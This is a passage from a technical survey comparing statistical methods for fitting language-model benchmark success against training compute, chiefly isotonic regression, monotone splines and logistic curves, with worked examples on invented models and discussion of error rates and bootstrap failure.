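A best-so-far score can also rise through luck. If each independent try succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n, which is a Weibull curve with k = 1. To measure the effect of luck, the researchers gave Opus 4.8 either one continuous 12-hour run or six separate two-hour runs on 17 tasks, and kept the best result of the six. The continuous run scored 43.0, and the best of the separate runs scored 36.1. Accumulated experience clearly helped, but many other kinds of learning would also beat repeated fresh starts, so the result does not establish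 the y(1 − y) rule.

### Power laws on transformed accuracy

Some researchers transform the accuracy first and then fit a power law. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use

−ln Q = A/C^α

where Q is accuracy and A and α are constants for each benchmark. They present this as a simple power law for log accuracy. Solving for Q gives exp(−A/C^α), which is exactly the log-Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues used the same shape for the chance of a correct token, and it is also what Hu and colleagues' nearly straight lines imply. For multiple-choice tests, Krajewski and colleagues first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as zero. They estimate the guessing level from ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10^17 FLOP.

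They chose this form because accuracy on some benchmarks first accelerated with compute and then slowed down, a pattern an ordinary power law cannot fit. They used 130 training runs, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and twelve benchmarks. They fitted the curve to runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and used it to predict accuracy for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, against 2.5 for a broken power law with one break. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve benchmarks, so the argument for the simpler one is mostly that it predicts as well with two constants instead of six. Both had their largest errors on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, at 5.6 and 8.1 points.

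A second comparison shows why a close fit is a poor guide to prediction.

| Method | Error on the data used for fitting (root mean square) | Error on larger models (mean absolute) |
|---|---|---|
| Power law on log accuracy | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| Broken power law | 0.007 | 0.020 |
| Compute to loss, then a straight line to accuracy | 0.023 | 0.044 |
| Compute to loss, then a logistic curve to accuracy | 0.017 | 0.047 |

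The broken power law fitted the smaller models best but predicted the larger ones less well than the simpler formula. Likewise, a logistic second stage fitted better than a straight line but predicted slightly worse. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the poor two-stage forecasts to first-stage errors that the second stage amplifies. Bhagia and colleagues found the same on their two worst benchmarks. None of the four methods fits a logistic curve directly to log compute, so we cannot tell from the table whether the log-Gompertz shape is better than the log-sigmoid.

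The formula also doesn't help much with thresholds. Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to runs that scored at least five percentage points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. They also report that forecasts become reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varies by task. The method therefore requires models that already show the ability.

*Universal scaling law* (Bu, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead fits a power law to the logit of accuracy, ln((accuracy − a)/(1 − accuracy)), where a is the floor. It compares this fit on HellaSwag, a four-choice test of completing everyday descriptions, with an ordinary sigmoid in log compute that has a floor of 25% and a free ceiling, and describes the two as similar.

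The similarity is expected, because this logit is a straight line in log compute on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%. A power law with a small exponent is nearly straight too, unless the data cover a very wide range. Bu and colleagues found an exponent of about −0.09 for loss. If the exponent for the logit were the same, the logit's slope would shrink by about a fifth with each tenfold increase in compute. That is hard to see over one or two tenfold increases, but over five the slope would fall by almost two thirds. The agreement on HellaSwag shows that either formula fits well enough within the tested range.

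### Predicting a take-off while every model is at chance

All of these forecasts need some models that have already begun to improve. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) addresses the harder case in which every available model still scores about as well as guessing. It uses fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task itself. Fine-tuned models began to improve on a task at a weaker level of general ability than untuned ones, and more examples lowered that level further. The researchers could therefore measure where improvement began with several amounts of fine-tuning data and extrapolate back to almost none.

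They described accuracy with a hinge:

accuracy = B + A·max(E − L, 0)

Accuracy stays at a baseline B until the model's loss on general text, L, falls to E, and then rises linearly as L falls further. The take-off point E depends on the number of fine-tuning examples D through E = k·(ln D)^α + c. All the constants are fitted together. Setting D to the handful of examples in an ordinary test prompt then gives the predicted take-off point for a model that has not been fine-tuned.

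To check the method, they used saved checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open family of models. They fitted the formula to the 3-billion-parameter version, which was still near chance on four benchmarks, and compared the forecasts with the 7- and 13-billion versions, which had risen above chance. All four forecasts came within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the point where performance took off. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how far ahead the forecast would have worked. The lead was a factor of 4.3 in compute on MMLU, 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on the grammar test CoLA and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA. For comparison, they cite OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which spanned a factor of 1,000 in compute but covered tasks where smaller models had already begun to improve.

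Snell and colleagues also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the three Llama 2 models solved between 0.04% and 0.16%. They predicted that performance would take off at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion, but the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. The predicted take-off was only 0.15 nats below that model's loss. At that scale, an error of 0.1 nats, which they would have counted as a success, could throw off the estimate of the necessary model size by more than a factor of two.

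The hinge also has a sharp corner whether or not the real curve does. A log-sigmoid with a floor has no take-off point, but fitting a hinge to it would still produce one, roughly where the improvement becomes large enough to detect with the number of questions available. However, Snell and colleagues found that MMLU and CommonsenseQA still had a flat stretch followed by a rise when they scored the probability of the correct answer, so the pass mark alone does not create the pattern. The 0.16% on APPS could be noise around zero or the beginning of a smooth climb, and the tester cannot tell which with one answer per problem.

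## Isotonic regression: how it works, its steps and its errors

All the curves so far come from formulas, but isotonic regression assumes only that success never falls as compute grows. Suppose n models, in order of increasing compute, have observed success rates y₁, y₂, …, yₙ. Isotonic regression chooses the fitted rates f₁, f₂, …, fₙ that minimise

w₁(y₁ − f₁)² + w₂(y₂ − f₂)² + … + wₙ(yₙ − fₙ)²

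subject to f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ … ≤ fₙ. For pass-or-fail tests, each weight w is the number of attempts that model made. Exactly one set of fitted rates solves the problem, and the analyst has no floor, ceiling or slope to choose.

### The pooling algorithm

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm is the standard way to compute the fit. It works through the models from left to right. When a model has a lower rate than the one before it, the algorithm replaces both rates with their weighted average and treats the two models as one block. If the new average is lower than the rate of the block to its left, the algorithm merges that block in too. It finishes when no block has a lower rate than the one before it.

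In the running example of six invented models with 20 attempts each, only one pair is out of order. The model at 10^22 FLOP passed 7 attempts and the one at 10^23 passed 6, so the algorithm gives both a rate of 13/40, or 0.325. This is between the neighbouring models' rates of 0.05 and 0.40, so no other rates change.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Successes in 20 attempts | Observed rate | Isotonic fit | Logistic fit |
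|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 10^22 | 7 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.19 |
| 10^23 | 6 | 0.30 | 0.325 | 0.36 |
| 10^24 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 10^25 | 16 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 10^26 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

A block can grow to include more models. If the model at 10^24 had passed only 5 of its 20 attempts, its rate of 0.25 would have been below the two-model block's rate of 0.325, and the algorithm would have merged all three models into a block with a rate of 18/60, or 0.30.

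The same fit can also be found by plotting the running total of passes against the running total of attempts, which gives the points (0, 0), (20, 1), (40, 8), (60, 14), (80, 22), (100, 38) and (120, 57). The slope between neighbouring points is a model's observed pass rate. If a string is pulled tight underneath the points from the first to the last, its slopes are the isotonic fit. The string touches every point except (40, 8), which is half a pass above the straight line from (20, 1) to (60, 14), whose slope is 0.325.

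There is also an explicit formula, which Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, use to derive much of the method's error theory. With equal weights, it is

fⱼ = min over v ≥ j of [ max over u ≤ j of the average of y_u, …, y_v ]

The fitted rate for model j is the lowest of a set of maxima, one for each possible right-hand end v. Each maximum is the highest average over any run of models that includes j and ends at v. For the model at 10^23, the highest average is 0.325 for runs ending at that model and at least 0.35 for runs ending at any model further right, so the fitted rate is 0.325.

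Least squares and maximum likelihood gave different midpoints for the logistic curve, but they give the same isotonic fit if least squares weights each model by its number of attempts. Under either criterion, the fit to each of the two out-of-order models is best at its observed rate and gets steadily worse on both sides. If the best fit gave the model at 10^22 a strictly lower rate than the one at 10^23, moving at least one of these rates slightly towards its observed value would improve the fit without breaking the order. The two models must therefore share a rate, and under both criteria the best shared rate is their total passes divided by their total attempts. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, rely on this equivalence in medical dose-response studies, which have much the same structure as tests of AI models, with a few doses in place of models and patients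 in place of attempts.

### Reading off a crossing point

The algorithm produces a fitted rate for each model but no curve between them. Isotonic regression allows any value between two neighbouring rates, a choice that Vovk, Petej and Fedorova (2015) call "somewhat arbitrary" in *Large-scale probabilistic prediction with and without validity guarantees*. Oron and Flournoy recommend connecting the rates with straight lines as the safest option when there are few points.

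In the example, the isotonic fit rises from 0.40 at 10^24 FLOP to 0.80 at 10^25. A straight line between these points on a logarithmic compute axis reaches 0.50 a quarter of the way along, at 10^24.25, or 1.8×10^24 FLOP. The logistic curve reaches 0.50 at 10^23.67, or 4.7×10^23 FLOP. The two estimates of the compute needed for a success rate of 0.50 therefore differ by a factor of almost four on the same data.

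Most of the disagreement between the two fits comes from the model at 10^24. The logistic fit puts its success rate above the observed 40%, attributing part of the low score to chance, while the isotonic fit keeps it at 40%. Three more passes by that model would move the isotonic crossing down to 10^23.78, about a third of its previous compute, but would lower the logistic crossing only by a factor of 1.5.

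Ignoring distant models can also be an advantage. In the earlier example of a stray failure, six models scored 0, 2, 10, 18, 20 and 20 out of 20. One wrong answer by the largest model moved the logistic curve's 80% crossing by more than half. The isotonic fit pools the last two models at 39/40, and its 80% crossing stays at 10^23.75 FLOP.

The pooling depends only on the order of the models, so the fitted rates are the same on any axis, but the straight lines between those rates depend on the axis. A quarter of the way from 10^24 to 10^25 is 3.25×10^24 FLOP on a linear compute axis, nearly twice the value from the logarithmic axis. Without further assumptions, the fitted rates show only that the crossing is somewhere between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

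A level that coincides with a flat block has no single crossing point, as with 32.5% in the example, where the fit is flat from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP. Oron and Flournoy's modification, centred isotonic regression, shrinks each block to one point at its average position, here 10^22.5, and joins the resulting points with straight lines. The 50% crossing stays where it was, but the 30% crossing moves from 8×10^21 to 2.3×10^22 FLOP. In their simulations with realistic curves and small samples, centred isotonic regression substantially reduced the error whenever some observed rates were out of order. The resulting curve rises steadily except possibly at its ends, but it still has corners, which the smooth methods in the next section avoid.

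### Steps without jumps

An isotonic fit consists of flat blocks separated by steps, whatever the true curve looks like, so a step in the fit is not evidence that the true curve jumps. For example, a logistic curve with a slope of 2 rises smoothly from 27% to 73% between two models tenfold apart in compute if its midpoint is halfway between them. Even with no noise, the isotonic fit to those two models is a step of 46 percentage points.

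Noise also adds steps to the fit. Guntuboyina and Sen simulated 60 noisy observations of a smooth cubic curve. The fit was almost constant across the middle 40% of the range, where the curve was fairly flat, and had many short blocks near the ends, where the curve was steep. The positions of the blocks therefore give some information about where success is rising quickly, but their edges depend partly on noise.

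Isotonic regression can produce steps even when the true success rate is constant. If the noise is normally distributed, the expected number of distinct fitted values for n models is then 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is 2.45 for six models and 4.7 for sixty. A fit to six equally capable models would have at least one step five times out of six. If each had a true success rate of 50% and made 20 attempts, the fitted rate would climb by about 11 percentage points on average from the smallest model to the largest, purely because the method lets the fitted rate rise with noise but never fall.

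Chatterjee, Guntuboyina and Sen (2015) explain in *On Risk Bounds in Isotonic and Other Shape Restricted Regression Problems* that the number of distinct fitted values also measures how flexible the fit is. The isotonic fit to the six models has five distinct values, so it behaves roughly like a curve with five parameters, while the logistic curve has two. The isotonic fit removes hardly any noise, and its standard error at 10^24 FLOP is about as large as the raw rate's.

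Plateaus should be interpreted as cautiously as steps. The plateau at 32.5% exists because one model passed one attempt fewer than a smaller model did. A plateau can also hide a real decline. If the true success rate falls anywhere, isotonic regression estimates the closest non-decreasing sequence, which is constant when the rate falls steadily throughout. The U-shaped trends that Wu and Lo found on easy questions would appear as a plateau followed by a rise. Plotting the observed rates next to the fit makes such declines visible.

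### How quickly the error shrinks

The standard theory covers data with many points along the axis, such as one attempt at each of n evenly spaced amounts of compute. It assumes independent errors with mean zero and finite variance. If the true curve is smooth and rising at the point of interest, the error of the isotonic fit there shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), compared with n^(−1/2) for a logistic fit when the true curve is logistic. Halving the error therefore takes eight times as much data with isotonic regression and four times as much with a correct logistic curve.

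Guntuboyina and Sen give the size of the isotonic error as well as its rate. For large n, it is approximately

(4σ²s/n)^(1/3) × Z

where σ² is the variance of one observation, s is the slope of the true curve with the whole range of the axis counted as one unit, and Z is a random number from a fixed distribution (Chernoff's) with a standard deviation of about 0.51. The table applies this formula to a logistic curve with b = 2 at its midpoint, with single attempts spread evenly over five decades of compute centred on the midpoint.

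| Attempts, each at a different amount of compute | Typical isotonic error (percentage points) | Typical error of a correct logistic fit (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| 8,000 | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| 64,000 | 1.7 | 0.3 |

Isotonic regression compares worst with logistic regression here, because a single logistic curve describes all the data. If the true curve isn't logistic, more data reduces the logistic fit's error only until it reaches the gap between the true curve and the closest logistic one. If that gap is 10 percentage points at the compute level of interest, and the true curve is about as steep there as in the table, isotonic regression becomes more accurate after roughly 250 attempts. If the gap is only 3 points, it takes more than 11,000. A slightly wrong logistic curve can therefore be the better choice for any dataset a tester is likely to have.

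Isotonic regression locates a threshold crossing more precisely where the true curve is steeper. In the formula, making the curve eight times steeper doubles the error in the fitted success rate. But a given error in the success rate then corresponds to an eighth of the distance along the compute axis, so the error in the crossing point falls to a quarter of its previous size.

Isotonic regression does much better when the true curve is flat in places. At a point inside a flat stretch, the error shrinks as n^(−1/2), as it would for a correct parametric curve, because the algorithm pools more and more observations with the same true rate. For a curve made of k flat pieces with normally distributed noise, Guntuboyina and Sen report that the average squared error over the whole curve is at most

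(σ²k/n) × ln(en/k)

where e is 2.718. Somebody who knew exactly where the pieces began and ended could average the data within each piece and get σ²k/n. The logarithm is the price of having to find the edges from the data. With one jump, k is 2, and for 1,000 attempts the logarithm is about 7, so the typical error is at most 2.7 times as large as it would be with the edges known. For a curve that rises everywhere, the average squared error shrinks only as n^(−2/3). Chatterjee and colleagues show that rates between these extremes also occur, and that no method that assumes only monotonicity can do much better near most of the curves they study.

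The three invented datasets from the discussion of logistic fits show how the two methods differ. In the dataset with a single jump from 20% to 80%, the logistic curve with its limits fixed at 0 and 1 was 21 points too high just before the jump, and more attempts would not remove that error. Isotonic regression reproduces the exact rates. With 20 attempts per model, it would often pool much of the data on each side of the jump. If it pooled all three models on one side, their estimated rate would have a standard error of about 5 points. Isotonic regression also follows the two-step data, which the logistic curve turned into a gradual rise. For the straight climb, where the logistic fit was never more than three points off, isotonic regression would only have added noise.

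These rates depend on adding new points along the axis. If a developer instead runs more attempts on the same six models, and their true success rates differ, the observed rates will eventually fall in the right order. The algorithm then pools nothing, and the error at each model shrinks as n^(−1/2), where n is the number of attempts per model. But the extra attempts provide no information about success rates at compute levels between the models. Saved checkpoints from a training run provide many more points along the axis, although neighbouring checkpoints are too similar to count as independent observations.

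### The ends of the curve

The fit is least reliable at its two ends, where a reader would look for the floor and the ceiling. For the smallest model, the min-max formula reduces to the lowest of the running averages y₁, (y₁ + y₂)/2 and so on, so the fitted rate is always at or below the observed rate. For the largest model, it is always at or above the observed rate. The fit therefore tends to put the floor too low and the ceiling too high, which exaggerates the total rise.

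Testing more models elsewhere doesn't fix this, because the smallest model's noise stays in the estimate however many larger models are tested. In technical terms, the fit is inconsistent at the ends, which Guntuboyina and Sen attribute to the small number of constraints near the boundary. Extra attempts on the smallest and largest models help, as do limits on the fitted rates, if the tester has good independent reasons for those limits.

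Fitted rates of exactly 0 or 1 cause problems when analysts judge a fit by its predictions. Log loss, a common score for predicted probabilities, is −ln p for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure, where p is the predicted probability of success. If the smallest model fails all 20 attempts, its fitted rate is 0, and a single success by that model in held-out data makes the log loss infinite. Such a success would not be surprising, because a model with a true success rate of 5% has a 36% chance of failing 20 attempts in a row and a 64% chance of passing at least one of the next 20. Replacing 0 with a small number keeps the loss finite, but the result then depends on the number chosen, just as Epoch AI's index depends on how it adjusts scores of 100%.

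Vovk and colleagues offer a more principled remedy, the Venn–Abers predictor. For each new attempt, it fits isotonic regression twice, once with an imaginary failure added at that point and once with an imaginary success. For the model with 20 failures, the two fits give 0 and 1/21. A formula designed for log loss combines them into a prediction of 1/22, or 4.5%, which keeps the loss finite. If the observations are exchangeable (their order carries no information), one of the two fitted probabilities is always perfectly calibrated, meaning that, for example, 30% of the cases where it equals 30% succeed. Which one is calibrated depends on the outcome, so it can't be identified in advance. In experiments by Vovk and colleagues, a version that also used cross-validation was consistently more accurate than both sigmoid and ordinary isotonic calibration.

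Isotonic regression cannot forecast beyond the largest model. With only the first four models in the example, the highest fitted rate would be 0.40, and the fit would imply only that any 50% crossing is above 10^24 FLOP. A logistic curve fitted to the same four models crosses 50% at about 3×10^24 FLOP. This forecast looks reasonable given the full data, but its standard error is about 0.9 orders of magnitude, so the 95% interval extends by a factor of more than 50 in each direction. The interval also assumes that the logistic formula is right.

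### Error bars and the failure of the bootstrap

The formula for the isotonic error is awkward to use for error bars because it contains the true slope s. The slope can't be estimated directly from the fitted curve, which is either flat or in the middle of a step. Analysts often use the bootstrap instead. They draw a new dataset of the same size at random from the observations, with repeats allowed, and refit the curve. They do this thousands of times and use the spread of the refitted curves to estimate the error.

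The bootstrap gives the wrong spread for isotonic regression, even with more data. The clearest results come from a closely related method, the Grenander estimator, which fits a never-increasing curve to a probability density using the same kind of tight-string construction. Its error also shrinks as n^(−1/3). *Bootstrapping the Grenander estimator* (2008) proved that the ordinary bootstrap is invalid for this estimator. Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe (2010), in *Inconsistency of bootstrap*, found that drawing new data from the fitted curve instead of the observations also fails. They also concluded that the bootstrap estimate of the error does not converge as the sample grows, although one step of their argument relies on simulation. According to Guntuboyina and Sen, both main forms of the bootstrap for regression fail in the same way.

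The bootstrap fails because of the steps. The real data come from a smoothly rising curve, but the bootstrap draws its data from a dataset or fit that is rough at the scale that determines the error. *Bootstrap-Assisted Inference for Generalized Grenander-type Estimators* (2023) attributes the failure entirely to this mismatch. Resampling reproduces the random noise well enough but not the smooth local shape of the true curve, so the paper's corrected bootstrap changes only how that shape is estimated.

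Another remedy is the m-out-of-n bootstrap, which draws m observations instead of n, where m grows with n but much more slowly. A fit to fewer observations has wider blocks, and at that coarser scale the small steps in the original data look like a smooth rise. The refitted curves vary too much because they use less data, so the analyst multiplies their deviations by (m/n)^(1/3). With n = 1,000 and m = 100, that factor is 0.46. Sen and colleagues proved that this works for the Grenander estimator under mild conditions on m. They also proved that a smoothed bootstrap works. It draws new data from a smoothed version of the fitted curve. The analyst must choose m or the amount of smoothing, and with a modest sample that choice can noticeably change the error bars.

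Likelihood-ratio intervals avoid both choices. The analyst proposes a value for the curve at some point, refits isotonic regression so that it passes through that value, and measures how much worse the fit becomes. The interval contains all the values that worsen the fit by no more than a cutoff. When the true curve is rising at that point, the cutoff doesn't depend on the slope, so the analyst doesn't need to estimate the slope.

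The same idea gives an interval for a crossing point. In the six-model example, suppose the 50% crossing is between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP. The fitted rate at 10^24 must then be at least 50%, although the model there passed only 40% of its attempts. Twice the loss in log-likelihood is 0.8, well below the 5% cutoff of about 2.3. A crossing between 10^22 and 10^23 would also require a fitted rate of at least 50% at 10^23, which raises the figure to 4.0. A crossing just above 10^25 gives 7.7. The data are therefore compatible with a crossing anywhere from 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP, a hundredfold range, whereas the logistic interval spans a factor of ten. The cutoff comes from large-sample theory and is only a rough guide for six models, but the more familiar chi-square cutoff of 3.8 gives the same range.

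For studies with few doses, Oron and Flournoy calculate an interval for each dose directly from the counts instead of using the bootstrap, then narrow it by assuming that the rates never fall as the dose rises. Before this narrowing, a standard interval for the model at 10^24, which passed 8 of 20 attempts, runs from 22% to 61%. Most of the uncertainty about the crossing comes from having so few attempts near it.

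### Evidence from probability calibration

The best direct evidence on how much data isotonic regression needs comes from machine learning. Many classifiers give each case a score that ranks cases well but is not a reliable probability. To calibrate the scores, researchers take cases with known outcomes and fit the probability of a positive outcome against the score, usually with either a logistic curve (Platt scaling) or an isotonic regression. This is the same statistical problem as fitting success rates against compute, with the score in place of compute.

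Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities With Supervised Learning*, compared Platt scaling with isotonic regression using ten types of classifier on eight classification problems. For nine of the types, they varied the number of calibration cases from 32 to 8,192, doubling it each time, and measured the squared error of the resulting probabilities. Platt scaling was better for all nine types when there were fewer than about 200 to 1,000 cases. With 1,000 or more, isotonic regression was always at least as good.

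The benefit of isotonic regression depended on the shape of the correction needed. Boosted trees and support vector machines needed an S-shaped correction, which the logistic curve in Platt scaling can supply. For them, isotonic regression eventually matched Platt scaling but did not beat it. Naive Bayes predictions are too close to 0 and 1, so they need a correction that is steep at the ends and flat in the middle, and isotonic regression was clearly better for them once it had enough data. These results agree with the error theory, in which a correct logistic curve keeps its advantage but a badly wrong one loses it within a few hundred observations.

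Neither method was clearly better in a recent comparison on AI evaluation data. In *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a logistic curve and isotonic regression to predict human scores from 1 to 5 for art criticism, using an AI judge's scores. The logistic curve was more accurate with 50 and 295 training examples and isotonic regression with 100 and 200, but their average errors never differed by more than 0.005 points. Isotonic regression's results varied 1.6 to 2.7 times as much as the logistic curve's from one random sample to another. Neither method had much to correct, since even the better one reduced the error of the raw scores by less than 3%.

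The figure of 1,000 cases does not carry over directly to graphs of success against compute. In the calibration experiments, the cases were spread over many scores, but 1,000 attempts divided among six models give only six positions on the compute axis, and repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana also measured average error over all cases, which can be small even if the curve crosses 50% in the wrong place. Graphs of success against task length are closer to the calibration setting, because a benchmark may contain hundreds of tasks of different lengths.

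## Monotone curves that are also smooth

An isotonic fit has steps even where the true success rate rises smoothly, while a logistic curve always has a single S-shape. Several methods between these extremes let the data shape the curve but limit how abruptly it can change. The analyst chooses that limit, which largely determines how sharp a threshold the fitted curve can show.

### Building a monotone spline

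A spline is a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that meet at points called knots. In *Monotone Regression Splines in Action*, Ramsay (1988) modeled dose-response curves and answers to test questions, among other things, with splines that never decrease.

I-splines are built from a row of overlapping humps along the axis, each spanning at most a few knots and having an area of 1. Each I-spline gives the area under one hump up to a given point, so it starts at 0, rises across the hump and then stays at 1. A weighted sum of I-splines cannot fall as long as no weight is negative.

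For the running example of six invented models, a single knot at 10^23.5 FLOP and triangular humps give three I-splines, made of quadratic pieces.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Early I-spline (I₁) | Middle I-spline (I₂) | Late I-spline (I₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10^22 | 0.64 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10^23 | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 10^24 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 10^25 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.36 |
| 10^26 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

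The weighted sum could exceed 1, so the analyst treats it as log-odds and converts it to a success rate with the logistic function:

g(x) = a + w₁I₁(x) + w₂I₂(x) + w₃I₃(x)

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(x)))

The constant a can be any number, but the weights must be zero or more. If the weights are in the ratio 1:2:1, the three I-splines add up to a straight line in log-odds, which is a logistic curve; other ratios bend the line. With a = −2.35 and weights of 1.1, 2.2 and 1.1, the formula gives the earlier logistic fit, with its slope of 0.88 per decade.

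Maximum likelihood gives a = −2.38 and weights of 1.96, 0 and 3.98. Without the constraint, the middle weight would have been slightly negative. With that weight at zero, the curve levels off at about 40% near the knot and then climbs again. The logistic curve does not show this plateau, which may be noise, since the spline has four parameters and is fitted to six models. The spline crosses 50% at 2.0×10^24 FLOP, close to the isotonic estimate of 1.8×10^24 and more than four times the logistic one. Models with too little data for their own splines can share one, as in some analyses of METR's task-length data.

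The logistic function also brings back the problem of separation, so the weights may need a penalty to keep them finite.

### How many knots

Meyer (2008), in *Inference Using Shape-Restricted Regression Splines*, argues that monotone splines are much less sensitive to the choice of knots than ordinary splines, because the constraint rules out the spurious peaks and dips that extra knots allow. But too few knots can still hide a steep rise. Meyer simulated observations of a logistic curve that rose from about 0 to about 5, with a noise standard deviation of 1. The typical errors were as follows.

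| Observations | Isotonic regression | Spline with two interior knots | Spline with four interior knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

The true curve went from 10% to 90% of its height over 44% of the axis. A spline with two knots, which divide the axis into thirds, was too coarse to follow that climb and did little or no better than isotonic regression. When the true curve was a straight line, two knots did best. Meyer's splines model the outcome directly instead of its log-odds, so a logistic curve is as hard to fit as any other steep rise. A spline in log-odds could match a logistic curve without any interior knots.

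The theory Meyer cites suggests using only two or three knots for up to about 500 observations, and more if the curve rises rapidly. An analyst looking for a threshold doesn't know in advance whether the curve rises that way.

Smoothing a monotone estimate reduces the data needed if the true curve is smooth. According to Meyer, Mammen showed in 1991 that smoothing makes the estimate's error shrink as n^(−2/5) instead of n^(−1/3). Halving the error then takes 5.7 times as much data instead of eight times.

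### Isotonic regression with a cap on the slope

Lipschitz isotonic regression adds one rule to ordinary isotonic regression: the fitted rate may not rise faster than a fixed slope s. It minimises the same sum of squares, subject to

0 ≤ fᵢ₊₁ − fᵢ ≤ s(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)

for each pair of neighbouring models, and joins the fitted rates with straight lines. The result has corners but no jumps. The table applies it to the six models with a cap of 25 percentage points per decade of compute.

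| Training compute (FLOP) | Observed rate | Isotonic | Isotonic with cap | Monotone spline | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| 10^22 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 10^23 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 10^24 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 10^25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 10^26 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
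| 50% crossing (FLOP) | | 1.8×10^24 | 1.3×10^24 | 2.0×10^24 | 4.7×10^23 |

The cap raises the fitted rate at 10^24 FLOP towards the much higher rate at 10^25. Lowering the cap to 20 points per decade moves the 50% crossing down to 8.7×10^23 FLOP, so the cap needs justification from outside the data. A cap of 25 points also rules out any logistic curve with a slope b above 1, because the steepest part of the curve rises at b/4 per decade.

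*Efficient Learning of Generalized Linear and Single Index Models with Isotonic Regression* (Kakade, Kanade and colleagues, 2011) used the cap to prevent overfitting. In a synthetic test with 600 cases and 400 input variables, only one variable affected the outcome, and the true chance of success was 50% for about a third of the cases. The uncapped version tended to fit these cases as the observed 0 or 1, while the capped version stayed near 50%. The squared error, as a fraction of the variance in outcomes, was 0.526 without the cap and 0.338 with it.

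That probably overstates the benefit for a graph of success against compute. The algorithm also had to combine the 400 variables into a single axis, so it could use irrelevant variables to sort successes from failures. Compute fixes the order of the models in advance, which leaves much less room for overfitting. On five real datasets, the two versions' errors differed by at most 0.01.

### Local linear fitting

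Local linear fitting assumes that the curve is smooth but not that it is monotone. To estimate the success rate at compute x, the analyst approximates the log-odds near x with a straight line:

ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)) ≈ a₀ + a₁(xᵢ − x)

The method fits a new logistic curve at each point x. It estimates a₀ and a₁ by maximum likelihood, multiplying each model's contribution by a weight that shrinks with the model's distance from x. It keeps only the curve's value at x, which depends on a₀ alone.

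The bandwidth h sets how quickly the weights shrink. *Model-free estimation of a psychometric function*, a guide to software for perception experiments, notes that the bandwidth matters more than the exact shape of the weights. With a small h, the curve follows the noise. A very large h gives nearly the same curve as an ordinary parametric fit, with the same bias. The software can choose h by cross-validation, by bootstrap or from a formula.

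In the running example, local linear fitting with bell-shaped weights and a bandwidth of 0.4 decades gives a success rate of 33.5% at 10^22 FLOP and 30.6% at 10^23, following the dip in the data. With a bandwidth of one decade, the curve rises from 24% to 34%. Local linear fitting is useful for checking whether success falls anywhere, which the monotone methods cannot show. But the result depends on the bandwidth, and a dip of one success in 20 attempts is weak evidence of a real decline.

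### What smoothing does to a jump

Suppose the true success rate jumps from 20% to 80% at 10^24 FLOP, and the tester has a great many models on both sides. Isotonic regression would place nearly the whole rise between two neighbouring models. The smoother methods would spread it out:

- With a cap of 20 points per decade, Lipschitz isotonic regression needs at least three decades to climb 60 points.
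- A spline that uses one triangular hump centred on the jump needs about one knot spacing for the middle 80% of the climb.
- Local linear fitting with bell-shaped weights needs about two and a half bandwidths for the same part of the climb.

With knots a decade apart, the spline would therefore make a jump look like a gradual rise over a tenfold range of compute. A smooth fitted curve is no evidence that the true curve is smooth, just as a step in an isotonic fit is no evidence of a jump. Methods that work in log-odds don't spread out a jump from 0% to 100% in this way, because their slopes can grow without limit, but they have the problem of separation instead.

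Refitting with closer knots, a smaller bandwidth or a higher cap can help show whether the width of the rise comes from the method or the data. If the rise keeps getting narrower, the earlier width came mostly from the method. If it stops narrowing while several tested models still lie inside it, the width probably comes from the data. A rise that narrows until it fills the gap between two models could be either a jump or a steep climb.

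### A sigmoid and a spline on thousands of models

In *Prescriptive Scaling* (February 2026), Zhang and colleagues compared a sigmoid with a monotone spline. They collected about 5,000 existing evaluations of language models, mainly from the Open LLM Leaderboard (a public ranking of downloadable models), and tested about 2,400 more models themselves. The six benchmarks cover instruction following, mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning. Most of the models are differently tuned versions of the same few base models, so the horizontal axis shows the base model's training compute.

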